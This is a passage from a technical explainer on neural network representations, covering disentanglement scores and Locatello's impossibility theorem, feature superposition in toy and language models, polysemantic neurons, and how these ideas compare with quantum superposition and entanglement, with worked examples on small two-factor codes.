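Such extreme cases seem to be uncommon among trained networks. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues found that MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked their networks similarly (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018). Most of the six scores they compared agreed strongly on three of seven datasets and mildly on the others. The exception was modularity, which checks whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor.

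*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later added scores for the code's size and its explicitness, or how easily a predictor can use it. The packed code (4x + c, 0) would probably score badly on explicitness, because a predictor would need a function that rises and falls repeatedly to read the hue from it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well sparse autoencoders and probes disentangle concepts in language models.

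### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from unlabelled data alone. The proof is easiest to follow for two factors, z₁ and z₂, drawn independently from normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

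u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are also independent and normal, with variance 1.

Suppose one program draws z₁ and z₂ at random and turns them into an image. A second program draws u₁ and u₂, rotates them into z₁ and z₂, and turns those into an image in the same way. The two programs produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a learner can't determine from the images alone which program was used. A code with one coordinate for z₁ and one for z₂ is perfectly disentangled for the first program but not for the second, because changing u₁ alone changes both coordinates.

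The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors whose distributions have a density. The proof stretches each factor separately until it has a normal distribution, applies a rotation in which every new coordinate depends on every old one, and then reverses the stretching. The resulting factors have exactly the original joint distribution, yet each depends on all of the originals. This works even for factors spread evenly over a square, although rotating the square directly would usually change its outline. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so infinitely many sets of factors fit the data equally well.

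Similar results had existed since 1999 in research on independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent signals from their mixtures. Recovery is possible if the mixing is linear and the signals aren't normally distributed, but generally not if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

The theorem concerns arbitrary image-making programs. Real images come from a more limited class, so a method could succeed by making the right assumptions about them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that researchers should state the assumptions behind their methods.

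### 12,600 trained networks

Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder to find out whether existing methods had useful assumptions built in. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. All six kinds add a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. Training each kind with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on seven datasets produced 12,600 networks, all with the same architecture and a code of ten numbers.

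The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random starting point, which often led a run with a poor setting to score higher than a run with a good one.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried several quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They also chose the method and penalty strength on a labelled dataset and tested whether that choice carried over. On the same dataset and score, with a new starting point, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected network 80.7 percent of the time. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent when the score was also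 different.

They also tested the common claim that disentangled codes let a model learn later tasks from fewer examples. They divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and found that codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. This result is weaker than the others, because few of the networks may have been disentangled enough to show a benefit.

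The datasets contained mostly synthetic images with a few factors that varied independently. The study therefore shows that these methods were unreliable even under favourable conditions. It is weaker evidence about methods with other architectures or some form of supervision.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest way around the theorem is to give the learner more than separate images, such as pairs of images with the information that only one factor differs within each pair. If the true factors are z₁ and z₂, a change in z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so the rotated explanation no longer fits. The pairs don't need labels giving the factor's name or value, which is why researchers call this weak supervision. Locatello and colleagues recommended such grouping information, along with the order of frames in a video and interaction with the environment. *Disentangling Factors of Variation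 Using Few Labels* (2019) explores a more direct remedy, a small number of labelled examples.

Interaction lets the learner cause the changes itself. If it repeatedly gives the command "move right" and compares the images before and after, it observes the effect of one transformation at a time. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) connects this idea to the definition by Higgins and colleagues. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) reports that no practical method was known for learning codes that satisfy that definition, and aims to provide one. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) describes networks trained on the effects of actions and suggests combining its method with the older penalties.

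Other researchers keep the unlabelled data but restrict the programs that could have produced them. They look for conditions that make the factors identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to harmless changes such as a new order or scale. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, describe factors by how they act on the data, without assumptions about how often their values occur. For example, suppose z₁ sets the brightness of an image's left half and z₂ that of its right half. The rotated factors u₁ and u₂ each change both halves, so a learner that requires every factor to have its own pixels can reject them. Matthes and colleagues prove that several conditions of this kind identify the parts of the code that belong to different factors, even when the factors are statistically dependent.

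These proofs are consistent with the theorem because they cover only data that meet their conditions. Colour and position in real photographs may not meet those conditions, since both affect the same pixels.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows how an assumption of independence can determine which factors are selected. A player's position on a field can be given by Cartesian coordinates (x, y) or by a distance and an angle. If positions are spread evenly over a rectangular field, x and y are independent, while the distance and angle are not, so the assumption favours x and y. On a round field, the distance and angle from the centre are independent instead, so the same assumption favours them. The paper argues that some codes are preferable even without independence, and mentions labels or other side information as a natural way to settle the choice.

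### Correlated factors

Many of the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested penalise statistical dependence between the numbers in the code. Chen and colleagues claimed that increasing this penalty produces more disentangled codes, and in their experiments lower dependence was associated with a higher MIG. But independence is different from disentanglement, because the rotated factors u₁ and u₂ are independent of each other, and a code that consists of them is still entangled with respect to z₁ and z₂.

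The parts of a disentangled code can still be correlated. Suppose every object is red or blue, and half the objects are on the left and half on the right. Of those on the left, 90 percent are red, and of those on the right, 90 percent are blue. A code with one number for position and one for colour is perfectly disentangled, because repainting an object changes only the second number, but the two numbers are strongly correlated.

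A penalty on dependence would make a network less likely to learn this code. If two normal factors have equal variance, their sum and difference are independent no matter how strongly the factors are correlated, so the penalty is lower for a code in which both coordinates mix both factors.

The MIG has the same weakness. In the example with red and blue objects, the colour coordinate carries 0.53 bits about position, and the position coordinate carries the full 1 bit. The gap is 0.47 for position and, by symmetry, for colour, so a perfectly disentangled code gets a MIG of 0.47. Its DCI disentanglement is still 1 if each predictor uses only the coordinate that gives the exact answer.

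*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) replaces independence with a weaker requirement, that every combination of values must be possible, however rare. Two correlated factors that each range from 0 to 1 meet this requirement if their possible pairs of values fill a square. Their sum and difference fill a diamond, because a sum near 2 forces the difference to be near 0. The sum and difference therefore fail the requirement, although nonlinear mixtures that fill the whole square can still meet it.

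Even when the factors are independent, a penalty on dependence may not make the parts of the code independent. In experiments by Locatello and colleagues, stronger penalties generally reduced dependence between the noisy numbers that the networks sampled. But researchers usually use each number's average as the code, and for most methods these averages became more dependent as the penalty grew.

### Single neurons and named factors

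Researchers also disagree about whether a disentangled code needs one coordinate per factor. Chen and colleagues require it and designed the MIG to check for it. Higgins and colleagues don't, so their definition allows the code (x + c, x − c), in which moving the object changes the code along one diagonal and recolouring it changes the code along the other. This code doesn't meet the stricter requirement because both coordinates depend on both factors. A layer can therefore be disentangled by Higgins and colleagues' definition even if none of its neurons represents only one factor.

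Others can therefore check a claim of disentanglement only if it names the factors and the parts of the code that represent them, as in "this layer is disentangled with respect to hue and position, with one neuron for each." Even then, the claim doesn't cover factors that nobody varied, such as lighting, and the layer may not be disentangled with respect to a different description of the same objects, as codes A and B show.

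Disentanglement in this sense differs from the absence of quantum entanglement, because it involves no quantum state and the mathematics is different. Separate operations on two qubits act on a tensor product, a structure that the linear definition by Higgins and colleagues excludes. The joint state of two qubits, treated as a code for the state of each one, therefore fails that definition even when the qubits are completely unentangled.

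## Feature superposition: more recoverable features than dimensions

A disentangled code gives each factor its own part of the code, so a layer with m neurons can represent at most m factors. Language models seem to represent many more than m properties. A widely studied explanation is feature superposition, in which the network stores features along overlapping directions and a decoder can still recover their values.

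Suppose a layer has m neurons and represents d features. Its activation vector h is then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. If wᵢ has length 1, the inner product of h with wᵢ equals fᵢ plus the interference, which is the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ over all the other features. Feature j contributes to this error only if it is active and its direction overlaps with wᵢ.

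### Three definitions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions on a chosen set of features. Every feature must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoder, which can be any function of h, must recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery gives 1, and always guessing the feature's average gives 0.

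A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it accurately enough, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. The French and dog features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are a linear case because a linear probe can recover both exactly.

Other papers use looser or different tests. For Elhage and colleagues, superposition means more features than dimensions, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) likewise describes a layer of dimension n that linearly represents many more than n features. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, say that two features are in superposition whenever their inner product is nonzero, although they also count features per dimension. The definitions give different answers for small codes:

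| Code in a layer of two neurons | More features than dimensions? | Nonzero inner product? | Overlap and recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) | No | No | No |
| French and dogs along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two independent features, both along (1, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| Three rarely active features, 120 degrees apart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

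When both features lie along (1, 0), the activation vector contains only their sum, so no decoder can determine which of them is active. Prieto and colleagues' recovery condition excludes this case.

### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues show when recovery works using three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart and have pairwise inner products of −0.5. In their example, the features never take negative values, and the decoder takes the inner product of h with each direction and then applies a ReLU.

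If only the first feature is active, with value 2, then h = (2, 0). The inner products are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, so the decoder recovers the feature values 2, 0 and 0 exactly. The same is true of any single active feature at any value.

If all three features have value 2, their directions cancel and h = (0, 0). An input with none of the features produces the same vector, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. If only the first two features have value 2, the decoder outputs 1, 1 and 0, so it finds the right features but halves their values.

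Recovery therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, averaging over the eight combinations gives the ReLU decoder an R² of 1 − p(1 + p)/(2(1 − p)). The best linear decoder leaves a third of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

| Probability that a feature is active | R² of the ReLU decoder | R² of the best linear decoder |
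|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.939 | 0.667 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 |

A decoder designed for values of 0 and 1 could do better. Each pair of active features also produces a distinct vector, so this decoder would confuse only "all three" with "none". For p = 0.1, its R² is about 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.05, these features fail the test with the ReLU decoder but pass it with this one.

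### How much overlap is unavoidable

At most m directions can all be at right angles to each other in m dimensions. With more than m, some overlap is unavoidable, and its total has a minimum. For d directions of length 1, the squares of the inner products, added over all ordered pairs, come to at least

d(d − m)/m

For five directions in a plane, this is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5.

The bound follows from the d × d matrix of all inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain vectors without turning them) add up to d. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least d²/m, the value it takes when those m are equal. The sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries equals the same sum. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d for the other entries.

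A regular pentagon meets the bound exactly. Each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The squares add up to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in total. Three directions 120 degrees apart together with two perpendicular ones also give 7.5, so the bound doesn't determine the arrangement.

It also leaves out the sign of each overlap, which affects a ReLU decoder. When one feature of the pentagon is active, the ReLU removes the −0.81 readings but not the 0.31 ones. The decoder can remove the 0.31 readings by multiplying every reading by 1.45 and subtracting 0.45 before the ReLU. A feature with value 1 then still reads as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a feature with value 0.5 reads as only 0.28.

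In wide layers, each overlap can be small. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to at least 90,000, but that total is spread over almost 100 million ordered pairs, so a typical overlap can be as small as 0.03. If 100 other features are active with value 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is about 0.3.

The number k of features active at once can therefore limit a layer more than the total number of features it could represent. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues that if a linear decoder must work for every combination of k active features, the width it needs grows almost as fast as k². Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, can use a decoder that searches for the fewest active features that explain h. The width this decoder needs grows only in proportion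 to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. In both cases, the required width depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm. These results apply to suitably designed feature directions, which a trained network may not have.

### The toy models of 2022

To find out whether training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed a list x of n feature values into m numbers and tried to reconstruct the list:

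x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. Multiplying a vector by Wᵀ takes its inner product with each of them, and b is a list of adjustable biases. Training minimised the squared error, weighting some features more than others.

In one experiment, networks had to represent 20 features in five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the networks represented the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. A network without a ReLU did this no matter how rarely the features were active. With a ReLU, the network stored more features along shared directions as they became rarer, starting with the less important ones.

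Superposition works better when features are rarely active, because they are then even more rarely active together. If five features are each active independently 5 percent of the time, exactly one is active in about 20 percent of inputs and two or more in about 2 percent. Negative interference is harmless when only one feature is active, so the network can represent an extra feature with little added error.

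Elhage and colleagues varied the importance and frequency of features in networks with one or two dimensions. They found that a feature could receive its own dimension, share dimensions with others or not be represented, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

They also measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives. With directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the direction's squared inner products with all directions, including itself. For three directions at 120 degrees, it is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, each of which matched a geometric arrangement:

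| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Separate arrangements occupied dimensions at right angles, so features in different arrangements did not interfere. The shapes also depended on the data. When the researchers made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the others moved towards it. Below a certain frequency, the network dropped that feature and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposites.

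Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to their model. Later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic objective tends to put features into one large group instead of small polygons and polyhedra. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains part of the original pattern with a proof that, under certain conditions, features must divide into separate groups, each forming a tight frame. (Tight frames with directions of equal length are the arrangements that meet the overlap bound.)

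Superposition also depends on a network's architecture. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to only a few of several smaller networks. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2022 report predicted less superposition in such models, but they found no direct test of that prediction. Toy experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues agree with it. Mixtures of experts stored fewer features per dimension than an undivided network with the same total number of parameters, and the sharp boundaries between outcomes disappeared. The undivided network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, though the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

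Evidence from full-size language models is less direct, because nobody knows their features in advance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues argued from a toy model that a network's loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, then found that it fell roughly as 1/m^0.91 in open language models. But this analysis treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and examines only the final step that turns activations into predictions, so it doesn't show that superposition causes the trend in the rest of the network.

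### Correlated features

Most of the 2022 experiments used features that varied independently, but in real text "December" and "Christmas" often occur together. Elhage and colleagues also tested some correlated features. Their networks put these at right angles if there was room, put them close together if there wasn't, and merged them into one if there was even less room.

Prieto and colleagues studied correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which of the 10,000 occurred in each of about 1.6 million passages. They then trained the toy model of 2022 to compress and reconstruct these lists of words. Each word is a feature with a known value, so the researchers could check every reconstruction.

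They found that interference can improve a reading. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always occur together and share the direction (0.71, 0). When they occur, h = (1.41, 0), and its inner product with either word's direction is 1. Half of each reading comes from the other word, so without interference each reading would be only 0.5. Two independent features with the same direction would be impossible to separate. Whether features are in superposition therefore depends on the data as well as the directions.

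If "December" occurs alone, both words have a readout of 0.5, which is a false signal for "Christmas". The trained network reduced such errors with a negative bias and the ReLU. A single month's contribution to "Christmas" helped when the two occurred together, while the contributions from all twelve months nearly cancelled.

The word "Beatles" shows how strong this effect can be. The network could barely reconstruct the word when it appeared alone, but reached an R² above 0.5 on real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages containing it.

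Prieto and colleagues also found the months arranged in a circle, as other researchers had found in language models. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the directions reflected these correlations. No month's direction was at right angles to the others, yet a linear decoder recovered the months' values with an R² of 0.98, so they were in linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold.

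How a network arranges features depends on how many dimensions it has. With 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 dimensions each feature had a direction at right angles to the rest. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours arrangements that use correlations. Storing d features at full length and filtering out the interference requires the squared weights to add up to about d, but using the correlations can reduce this to about m.

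A circle is not always a sign of superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative positions of pairs of American cities, using data in which the cities were not correlated. Its activations contained a map of the country because the network represented each city's two coordinates. The network's accuracy was 98 percent originally, 93 percent when they kept only those coordinates, and 22 percent when they removed only those coordinates. The map showed many possible values of two features rather than many features sharing a small space.

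These experiments show how correlations could produce shapes found in language models. They used small networks with a simple task, so they don't establish that the shapes in language models arise the same way.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

People sometimes confuse superposition with polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have at least one polysemantic neuron, but a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition.

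When two features are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. If French has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and dogs have (−0.71, 0.71), a French text that doesn't mention a dog produces 0.71 on both neurons, and an English text that mentions one produces −0.71 on the first and 0.71 on the second. There is no interference because the inner product of the directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

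This example relies on negative activations. If two directions are at right angles and have no negative entries, no neuron can have a nonzero entry in both. Activations just after a ReLU are never negative, so a neuron there that responds to two features is better evidence that their directions aren't at right angles, provided that the layer's activations are the sum of the features' contributions. It still doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons or that a decoder can recover them.

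Some tasks also favour mixed neurons. The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so a network that multiplies two numbers may have some neurons that depend on x + y and others that depend on x − y. Mixed neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and the features stayed there after training.

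Judging neurons by the inputs that activate them most adds another uncertainty. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those that most activated trained neurons. Nobody has measured how much superposition and the other causes each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

### Composition and superposition

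Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have long called a representation "distributed" when it uses several neurons to represent one thing. In his informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023), Olah argues that the term covers two competing strategies, composition and superposition. He takes his examples from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on codes for coloured shapes.

Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which make 16 kinds of object. A purely local code has one neuron for each kind. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and represents a red square by activating the "red" and "square" neurons. A dense code gives each of the 16 kinds its own pattern of activity across four neurons.

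The compositional and dense codes both use several neurons for one object, but a linear probe can read any colour or shape from the compositional code and can't read most of them from the dense code. In the compositional code, what a later layer learns about red squares can also carry over to red circles. A successful probe can mislead, though, because it can read "red" from the local code by adding the activations of the four neurons for red objects, even though that code has no separate feature for red.

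Composition and superposition compete because a fixed number of neurons can form only a fixed number of patterns. Ten neurons that are each on or off can form 1,024. Ten features that can occur in any combination use all of these patterns. Ten neurons can instead represent 1,024 items that never occur together, though reading them requires a nonlinear decoder. If at most two features are ever active together, there are enough patterns for 44 features, so sparse features allow both strategies.

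One of Thorpe's codes combines superposition with disentanglement. Green activates neurons A and B, and square activates D and E. Other colours share the neurons in the colour group, and other shapes share those in the shape group. Olah describes the colours as being in superposition with each other, and likewise the shapes. Repainting an object changes only the activity of the colour neurons, so the code is disentangled with respect to colour and shape.

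### Quantum superposition and other uses of the word

A quantum superposition is also a weighted sum of vectors, but the squared magnitudes of its weights give the probabilities of measurement results (the Born rule). Measuring a qubit leaves it in the state that matches the result, a change often called collapse, so measuring it again doesn't reveal the original weights.

If an activation vector is 0.6 times the French direction plus 0.8 times the dog direction, both features are present, and a suitable decoder recovers both 0.6 and 0.8 every time without changing the vector. The squares of the weights aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to one. Doubling an activation vector doubles the value of every feature, whereas doubling a quantum state's vector doesn't change the physical state.

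No measurement can always tell two overlapping quantum states apart, but a decoder can exactly recover features with overlapping directions if few enough are active.

Adding feature vectors together doesn't entangle them, because the sum is another vector in the same m-dimensional space. Even a quantum superposition isn't necessarily entangled. Entanglement requires a division into subsystems, and a set of feature directions doesn't provide one.

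Researchers also apply "superposition" to a language model's possible characters and to its search paths. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot asked to think of an object may reveal a different one each time the user regenerates the answer, because it had not chosen one. This is a probability mixture, like the machine that flips a coin to prepare 00 or 11, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents the characters internally. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a vector sum. It studies models that reason by feeding an output vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The models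 must determine which of two points can be reached from a starting point by following one-way links. Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this in at most as many steps as the longest route between two points, because each vector can combine several points that the search has reached. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training can produce such vectors in a simplified model. Zhu and colleagues compare these vectors to quantum states, but the sums involve no quantum measurement. Their proof also assumes that the vectors for different points are all at right angles, so the sums don't meet Prieto and colleagues' definition of feature superposition either.

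## The four tests applied to the same small codes

Suppose a network takes as input pictures of a single object that is either blue or red and is either on the left or on the right. Let a = 1 for red and 0 for blue, and b = 1 for right and 0 for left. These two factors give four kinds of picture, few enough to run all four tests by hand. The results depend on how the network's activations encode a and b.

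### The pair code and the four-axis code

The simplest code is a pair, (a, b), output by two neurons. Repainting the object changes only the first number and moving it changes only the second, so the code is disentangled. The feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so the code has no superposition. The points are the corners of a square, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings, all but exclusive-or (red or on the right, but not both) and its opposite. The entanglement test doesn't apply, because two numbers can't fill a grid with at least two rows and two columns.

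A four-axis code gives each kind of picture its own neuron instead:

| Picture | (a, b) | Pair code | Four-axis code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, left | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue, right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Red, left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Red, right | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The four numbers in each vector fill a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each position. A red object on the left gives the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which is the tensor product of (0, 1) for red and (1, 0) for left. All four vectors factor this way, so none is entangled.

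A flat boundary can separate each of the 16 labellings, which matches Cover's count for four independent vectors in four dimensions. One such boundary gives weight 1 to each neuron whose picture has the label 1 and weight 0 to the others, with a threshold of 0.5. For exclusive-or, the weights are (0, 1, 1, 0). If the features are the four kinds of picture, there is no superposition, because their four directions are at right angles.

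The four-axis code is not disentangled, and choosing different directions as its parts doesn't help. Let x = 2a − 1 and y = 2b − 1, so that both are 1 or −1. Now measure each vector along four new perpendicular directions, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (−1, −1, 1, 1)/2, (−1, 1, −1, 1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. The code becomes

(1, x, y, xy)/2

The first number never changes. The second changes only with colour and the third only with position, but the fourth changes when either factor does, so it belongs to neither the colour part nor the position part. The fourth number also lets a linear probe read exclusive-or, because xy is −1 exactly when the object is red or on the right but not both. Without it, the code would be disentangled, but no linear probe could read exclusive-or.

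The same conflict arises in every code for two factors. In a disentangled code, each vector is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. The four vectors then form a parallelogram, so a linear probe for exclusive-or can reach at most 75 percent accuracy if the combinations are equally common. Noise that doesn't depend on the factors can't raise that limit. If a linear probe does better on new examples, that is evidence that the layer does not disentangle the two factors. By this standard, the LLaMA layer in which Marks found the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" does not disentangle those two properties.

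### The same points as Bell states

A rotation of the four-axis code can turn its four vectors into the four Bell states:

| Picture | Bell code | Rows of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, left | (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 | (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71) |
| Blue, right | (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 | (0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71) |
| Red, left | (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0) |
| Red, right | (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0) |

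Both singular values of every grid are 0.71, so each vector has one bit of entropy, the maximum. The vectors still have length 1 and meet at right angles, so all 16 labellings remain separable, with weights that rotate along with the points. For exclusive-or, the weights are now (1, 1, 1, −1)/√2, and the four readings are still 0, 1, 1 and 0.

In a layer without a privileged basis, the rotation can therefore raise the entropy of every activation vector from zero to the maximum without changing the network's outputs.

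A disentangled code can also consist entirely of maximally entangled vectors. In the corner code (x, 0, 0, y)/√2, the first neuron holds the colour and the fourth holds the position. The code's grid has rows (x, 0)/√2 and (0, y)/√2, and both singular values are 0.71 for every picture. The four points form a square, so exclusive-or is not linearly separable. If the second neuron holds the position instead, every vector is a product, but the code is otherwise the same.

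These examples cover every combination of entanglement and separability:

| | Exclusive-or is separable | Exclusive-or is not separable |
|---|---|---|
| Every vector is entangled | Bell code | Corner code |
| No vector is entangled | Four-axis code | Corner code with y moved to the second neuron |

A linear probe and a quantum measurement recover different information from the corner code's four numbers. In quantum mechanics, a vector and its negative represent the same physical state. The pictures "red, right" and "blue, left" give (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 and its negative, so they give the same Bell state. The other two pictures both give the Bell state (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2. Measuring two qubits in one of these states can reveal whether x equals y, which is the exclusive-or, but nothing about colour or position separately. A linear probe on the activations can read the colour and the position but not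 the exclusive-or.

### Two features in one dimension

None of the codes so far has superposition. The smallest example with superposition comes from Shi and colleagues, who store two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features' directions are 1 and −1, so their inner product is −1 and the features overlap as much as possible.

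The decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is correct when neither feature is active (h = 0), when only f₁ is (h = 1) and when only f₂ is (h = −1). When both are active, they cancel, and the decoder reports that both are absent. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

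The best linear regression for f₁ predicts h/2 + p. It halves h because f₂ causes as much of the variation in h as f₁ does. The regression's R² is 1/2 for every p.

A linear classifier does much better than the regression. The threshold h = 0.5 separates inputs with f₁ from inputs without it, except when both features are active.

| Probability p | R² of the ReLU decoder | R² of the best linear regression | Inputs the threshold misclassifies |
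|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the ReLU decoder recovers both features if p is below about 4.8 percent. The features are then in nonlinear superposition under Prieto and colleagues' definition. If the two features never occurred together, f₁ would also be perfectly linearly separable, although a linear regression would still reconstruct it badly. A report that "a linear probe fails" on such a layer is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the probe was a classifier or a regression.

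Sharing the dimension is worthwhile only when the features are rare. Shi and colleagues compare the shared code with one that stores f₁ exactly and always reads f₂ as 0. The total squared error is 2p² for the shared code and p for the alternative, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because the alternative code could output the average of f₂ instead of 0. Its error would then fall to p(1 − p), and sharing would be better only when p is below 1/3.

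The code is not disentangled, because either feature changes its only number. It can't have a tensor product split with only one dimension.

### Generalisation across conditions

A probe can classify a property perfectly and still fail when something unrelated changes. A stricter test is to train a classifier for a using only pictures with b = 0, then test it on pictures with b = 1. In the example, the classifier learns to tell red from blue on the left and is tested on the right. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the accuracy of such a test cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) and average it over the possible choices of training conditions. They call a variable's format "abstract" if its CCGP is well above what randomly placed points would give.

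The pair code passes. Its training points are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the boundary midway between them is where the first number is 0.5. That boundary also classifies (0, 1) and (1, 1) correctly.

The classifier's accuracy on the four-axis code falls to chance. It trains on (1, 0, 0, 0) for blue and (0, 0, 1, 0) for red, so it learns the weights (−1, 0, 1, 0) and a threshold of zero. Its output for both test points, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), is exactly zero, so any noise would put each of them on a random side of the threshold. The classifier has learned nothing about the two neurons for objects on the right, even though a probe trained on all four kinds of picture would read colour perfectly.

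For additive codes, the result depends on how much the two feature directions overlap. Suppose setting a to 1 adds a vector u and setting b to 1 adds a vector w. A classifier trained at b = 0 takes the inner product with u and compares it with half of u · u. Changing b to 1 adds u · w, the interference from b, to every inner product. The classifier still works if the absolute value of this interference is less than half of u · u.

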